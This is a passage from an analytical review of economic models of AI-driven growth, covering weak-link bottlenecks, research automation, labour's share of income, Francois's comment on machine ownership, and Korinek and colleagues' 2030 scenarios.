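These figures come from a draft of 29 March 2026, which warns that the numbers may change. They already differ from those given in February. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that month, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The abstract that Jones and Tonetti circulated in February put the machines' lead at 5 points or more, on a slightly different measure. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, quotes growth of 13 percent by 2040 for the fastest scenario. The blogger thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows for, and so expects at least 30 percent by then.

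Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas, writing in September 2026, also expect something in between, with growth of 4 to 5 percent, and think 10 percent very unlikely within 10 to 15 years. Daron Acemoglu expected a smaller effect, calculating in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points.

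### How tight the bottlenecks are

Much of the disagreement is about the value of ε. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a survey that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87, while Jones and Tonetti set ε at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti have the better case for their number, since estimates for capital and labour are only an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks. But people find more substitutes when they have more time. Trammell and Korinek note that the elasticity between energy and other inputs is far below one over short periods and rises markedly over longer ones. If the same is true of tasks, an estimate from yearly data will be too low for a forecast to 2075.

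Another difference, which gets less attention than ε, is that Jones and Tonetti's formula keeps workers in their current tasks, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu let them move to the tasks that machines cannot do. In the bottom row of the table at ε = 0.3, output rises 3.6 times if workers stay where they are and only people can do the remaining twentieth of the work. Workers as a whole earn about 65 percent of income, so if they all moved to that work and did it equally well, it would have thirteen times as much labour, and output would rise about 47 times. Real workers would not all make good nurses or electricians, so the true figure lies somewhere within this wide range.

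Whether growth is explosive depends on how fast output rises as well as how much. In Erdil and Besiroglu's own pessimistic case, humans continue to do a quarter of tasks and ε is one third. Output still rises eightfold, but this counts as explosive growth only if it happens within about eight years. Over 40 years, the same increase would mean growth of a little over 5 percent a year.

### Whether some work stays human

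Jones and Tonetti suggest that some work may stay human for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten. If any fixed share of tasks stays human forever, long-run growth falls back to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that people still decide which matrix to invert, even though computers do the inversion almost instantly. He argues that growth will not speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

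Davidson grants that one essential human task would eventually hold back growth, but he doubts that a preference for human service could do so. For that to happen, nearly all spending would have to go to human carers, athletes and priests as everything else got cheaper. Governments would have to let military spending shrink towards nothing as a share of the economy, and any group that refused to spend this way would outgrow the rest. This argument seems right about preferences, but it does not rule out a limit on growth from tasks that machines cannot do.

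In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) traces the dispute largely to how seriously economists take weak links. He replies that innovation will be directed at the bottlenecks. Standard economics supports this, because the reward for automating a scarce task grows as the task takes a larger share of spending. But such incentives have been too weak before. Services subject to Baumol's cost disease have long been expensive, and their high prices have not made them improve quickly. Coey's reply therefore depends on AI being a general method for removing bottlenecks, able to solve problems that human inventors could not solve despite large rewards.

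### How fast ideas get harder to find

φ hardly affects whether growth explodes once machines make all the goods, as the chapter's third example implies, but it matters a great deal if research is automated first. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimate of about one third for the research term, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone cannot sustain growth without a growing population, let alone make it explode.

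It could still produce a long burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling every ten months. If it kept doubling at that rate for five years and all of it went into research, the virtual workforce would grow 64-fold. With a research term of one third, a 64-fold rise in total research effort eventually makes technology four times as productive.

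The economy-wide average of one third for the research term may also be misleading. The term is about 5 for semiconductors, if chip research owes nothing to progress elsewhere, and appears to be above 1 for AI software. Advances in these fields could therefore accelerate further advances even if ideas in general get much harder to find. Human researchers also differ in ability, while a laboratory can run many copies of its best model. Correcting for the falling average ability of human researchers raises the economy-wide figure to about three fifths. Trammell and Korinek's main doubt is about data. If progress depends on what people and firms learn by doing their work, even a million AI researchers as able as Einstein would soon have to wait for the rest of the economy to supply that data.

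### Whether the past can calibrate AI

Jones and Tonetti's method is attractive because most of the literature only shows what is possible. But no industry in their data has had machines that could do all its work, so even their fast projection extrapolates from automation much weaker than the AI in dispute. Their opponents' evidence is no stronger. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their own argument applies growth models outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them, and Davidson's loop last operated in rich countries in the nineteenth century. Very little can be ruled out on historical evidence, which is a reason to distrust any probability of explosive growth close to zero or one.

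*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November by METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. The same month, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Federal Reserve staff, however, find that AI has had only small effects on productivity in the wider economy.

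These findings are compatible because AI research is a tiny part of the economy and software is the field where returns to research look best. Trammell and Korinek add that if an explosion begins in research, there would be little sign of it beforehand in economic statistics, so the lack of such signs neither refutes nor supports the idea. Growth driven by machines that build machines should be easier to predict, because the output of robots and computer equipment would have to surge first. Trammell and Korinek report little sign of such a surge in the American data up to 2025.

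## Labour's share of income and Francois's comment

The chapter also claims that workers can keep about two thirds of national income while firms automate almost every task, provided that automation continues without ever finishing and investment keeps pace with it. If automation finished or ran too far ahead of investment, labour's share would fall to zero.

Wages can rise even when labour's share of income falls. In the chapter, a worker and a unit of capital are equally productive at an automated task, so if firms automated everything, each would earn A, the level of technology. Wages would then rise with technology while labour's share fell to zero, because the number of machines would grow and the number of workers would not. But wages would stay flat if A rose only because machines, and not people, got better at each task.

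### Capital shares and robots

Aghion and colleagues look for signs of automation in American data. The capital share has risen since at least 2000 in the economy as a whole and in many industries, including farming, construction, chemicals, motor vehicles, telecommunications and retail. Services such as education, government and health are the main exception. Their capital share fell a long way between 1950 and 1980, and Aghion and colleagues leave open why. Since 1990 it has been flat or has risen slightly.

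This is roughly what one would expect if automation had gone further in making goods than in teaching or nursing. But Aghion, Jones and Jones list other possible causes: business may have shifted towards "superstar" firms with high capital shares, firms may be charging higher markups, and unions have changed. They say that drawing conclusions would require a much more careful analysis.

Data on robots allow a more direct test. Motor vehicle makers installed more than 56 percent of the new industrial robots bought in 2014, and the next largest buyer, computers and electronics, installed under 12 percent. The capital share in transport equipment rose in the United States, France, Germany and Spain in recent decades, but it has fallen in Italy and Britain since 1995. Across American industries, Aghion, Jones and Jones find little correlation between the growth in robot use from 2004 to 2014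 and the change in the capital share. In a more formal study covering 1993 to 2007, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels also found no systematic relationship, although robot use was associated with higher labour productivity.

The missing correlation is weak evidence against the model. Robots were still a small part of the capital stock, and one industry bought over half of them, so the comparison depends heavily on that industry. The model also doesn't predict a simple correlation, because capital's share can fall back once an industry has accumulated enough cheap machines. The data are too weak to confirm or refute the chapter's account of income shares.

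In his review for The Unjournal, Benzell raised the separate problem that profits may have risen rather than returns to capital. The chapter assumes perfect competition, so it treats all income that does not go to workers as a return on capital. Statisticians usually measure capital's share as whatever remains after firms pay their workers, which includes any extra profit from pricing above cost. If such profits explain the rise in this measure, automation may not have raised capital's share. Trammell's preference for a model with a rising capital share would then lose much of its support.

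The labour share also doesn't show how labour income is divided among workers. The chapter draws on a study of British firms by Aghion and others, which found that firms with more research spending paid higher wages and employed a larger proportion of highly skilled staff. Yet low-skilled workers gained the most, proportionally, from working in such a firm. The proposed explanation is that an innovative firm has more to lose from an unreliable assistant and finds a trusted one hard to replace. Aghion, Jones and Jones expect firms that use a lot of AI to outsource more low-skilled work but pay a higher premium to the low-skilled staff they keep. This is a guess based on research spending, since they had no data on AI use.

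### Francois and a world where machines do everything better

So far, people have remained better than machines at something. Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, asks what happens if machines come to do everything better than people, including inventing better machines. He found the scientists at the conference convincing on this point, though he allows that it may be many generations away.

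His first concern is ownership. Each new machine comes from an earlier one, in a line that goes back to the last human inventors. Under ordinary property rights, those inventors and their heirs would own nearly everything. Market economies tolerate large fortunes partly because the prospect of one encourages invention. Francois argues that this reason disappears once machines do all the inventing, so society could share out the machines' income, or nationalise the machines, without slowing future growth.

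Francois expects the owners of intelligent machines to resist sharing the proceeds. Soviet elites ruled for decades after losing the population's cooperation, even without such machines to help them. Countries that protect property and tax innovators lightly will probably develop the machines first, and their values may make them worse than others at sharing the proceeds.

Francois then argues that people would still have work, because someone must decide what the machines are for. He assumes that safeguards against rogue machines succeed, so the difficulty is that human aims change. Suppose people programme the machines in 2035 to maximise human welfare. By 2050, people may care about other mammals as much as about themselves, or value machines for their own sake. The machines would still be pursuing the aims of 2035, and would have redesigned themselves many times along the way. People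 would have to find out what the machines were doing, explain it to citizens with little technical training, work out what those citizens now wanted and redirect the machines.

Francois doesn't think people could delegate all this work, because no fixed social objective exists to hand over. He cites Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule can turn people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. People would therefore remain "essential and nonsubstitutable", and consulting more citizens would create more of this work.

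### Whether managing the machines is a job

The claim that sharing would not slow growth needs qualifying. Once machines do the inventing, a tax can't discourage human inventors, but growth also depends on investment. In the chapter's economy with fully automated production, growth rises with the share of output that goes into new machines. A government that took over the machines and let people consume more of the output would slow growth. Owners might also expect to lose their machines as soon as the machines could invent, which would give them less reason to develop them. So Francois's argument is strongest for a transfer that nobody anticipates and that leaves investment unchanged.

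Francois's argument about work is good on who should have authority over the machines, but much weaker on employment. It doesn't imply that anyone would pay for this work. Citizens already vote and argue about politics for free. If a government paid them from the machines' income, their salaries would be a way of sharing that income, and would depend on the same political decision as any other. If a small elite kept the machines, it would have few people to consult, so the work would be scarcest in the societies where people most needed an income.

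Consulting many people also does not require many jobs. If every adult spent an hour a week on these questions, the total would equal one full-time job for every forty adults. Francois says that most human labour would go into managing the machines, but if there were no other work, that would be true even if managing them took very little labour.

Machines could also do much of the work Francois describes, such as monitoring other machines, writing explanations for the public and collecting people's views. He expects them to help, but replies that they would need human guidance because the aims themselves are under discussion. But a machine could have the aim of finding out what people currently want, and that aim would still apply when their values changed. Arrow's theorem does not show that people must do this work, since it applies to any procedure, whoever runs it. People have to choose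 an imperfect voting rule, and a machine could then count the votes. Only the choosing has to be done by people, and it may take very little labour.

### The last tasks

If Francois is right, firms can never automate the task of managing the machines. Jones and Tonetti show how much such tasks matter for income shares. In one version of their model, machines never take over the last 3 percent of tasks. Everything else eventually becomes almost free, so capital's share of income falls to zero. In another version, machines take over every task at a finite date, and capital's share rises to 100 percent. In an intermediate case, some human tasks always remain but their number shrinks towards zero, and capital's share stays near 37 percent.

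In the middle case, the long-run capital share is 1/(μ(1−ε)), where μ measures how steeply machines' productivity falls off on the last tasks. The worse machines are at those tasks, the larger labour's share of income. The March 2026 draft reports a long-run capital share of about 36 percent, using a μ of 3.46 and an ε of 0.3, but these values give 41 percent. A μ of 3.93 would give 36 percent, and the draft lists 3.93 as the value of a neighbouring parameter, so the two values are probably swapped.

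The model poses a dilemma for Francois's argument. If managing the machines is a weak link in production, the people who do it will eventually earn nearly all the income, so machine owners will not grow almost infinitely richer than everyone else. If it is not a weak link, output can grow without it, and it need not be well paid.

It would be hard to tell in advance which case applies. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth looks the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. The long-run division of income depends on a small group of tasks, and past automation provides almost no evidence about them.

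### Income shares by 2030

Over a few years, the speed of automation matters more than the last remaining tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) simulates the American economy up to the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September.

The Jones in question is Charles Jones, who has been on leave from Stanford and NBER as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026. In the author note to the published version of *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Summer 2026), he discloses that Anthropic approached him when the article was already in proofs. The chapter and the March draft with Tonetti predate the job, so it can't explain his emphasis on weak links. The scenarios do come from a company with a commercial interest in AI, but the paper sets out its equations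 and assumptions for readers to check.

In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. It either helps a worker with a task or does the task alone. The elasticity between tasks, ε, is 0.5, and labour starts with 60 percent of income. Korinek and colleagues assume three paths for AI and attach no probability to any of them.

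| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of this that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
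| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Three forces, each calculated from the model's equations, produce the fall in labour's share from 60 to 45 percent in the extreme case. AI takes on 27 percent of the work that people did, and the whole wage bill for that work passes to capital, however small the saving. This lowers labour's share by 16 percentage points. Machines then do the work at less than half the cost, and because tasks are weak links, that work's share of spending shrinks and labour regains 5 points. But the economy can't build data centres and other capital fast enough, so the return on capital rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent and labour loses another 4 points.

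Here automation far outpaces the accumulation of capital, the two forces that the chapter sets against each other. A larger supply of capital would help workers a good deal. If the economy could add any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the average wage in the extreme case would be 30 percent higher than without AI, instead of 10 percent higher. If capital responded only a third as strongly as the authors assume, the wage would be 9 percent lower than without AI. Even in the better of these cases, the labour share would fall to 49 percent, because workers would not regain the tasks that AI had taken over.

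The unemployment arises separately, because wages for cognitive work fall too slowly to keep everyone employed and a laid-off software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. If wages adjusted at once, unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6 percent, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. Electricians, builders and other non-cognitive workers gain because their work is now the scarce part of production.

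In the milder scenarios, AI takes over less work and creates some new tasks for people. It creates one for every two it automates in the modest case, and one for every four in the substantial case. The effect would be hard to notice in the modest case. In the substantial case, labour's share falls by four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose typical answers about AI imply a labour share of about 57 percent in 2030.

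The paper leaves out two things that would push the labour share in opposite directions. It assumes that machines do not get better at tasks they took over before 2024, although such improvements helped to sustain labour's share in the past. It also assumes that robots do not advance quickly, so physical work stays safe from automation.

Francois's question about sharing therefore arises long before machines do everything. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would compensate cognitive workers for their losses and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. But people in 2030 would still be inventing things and deciding how much to invest, so his argument that sharing does not reduce growth would not yet apply. A tax that discouraged investment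 would make capital scarcer, which in this model lowers wages.

Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the scenarios, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often hand to Anthropic's model Claude. Korinek says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities and use are growing. The lack of a significant effect so far does little to distinguish between the scenarios, because all three start from the same mid-2026 measurements and barely diverge before 2028.
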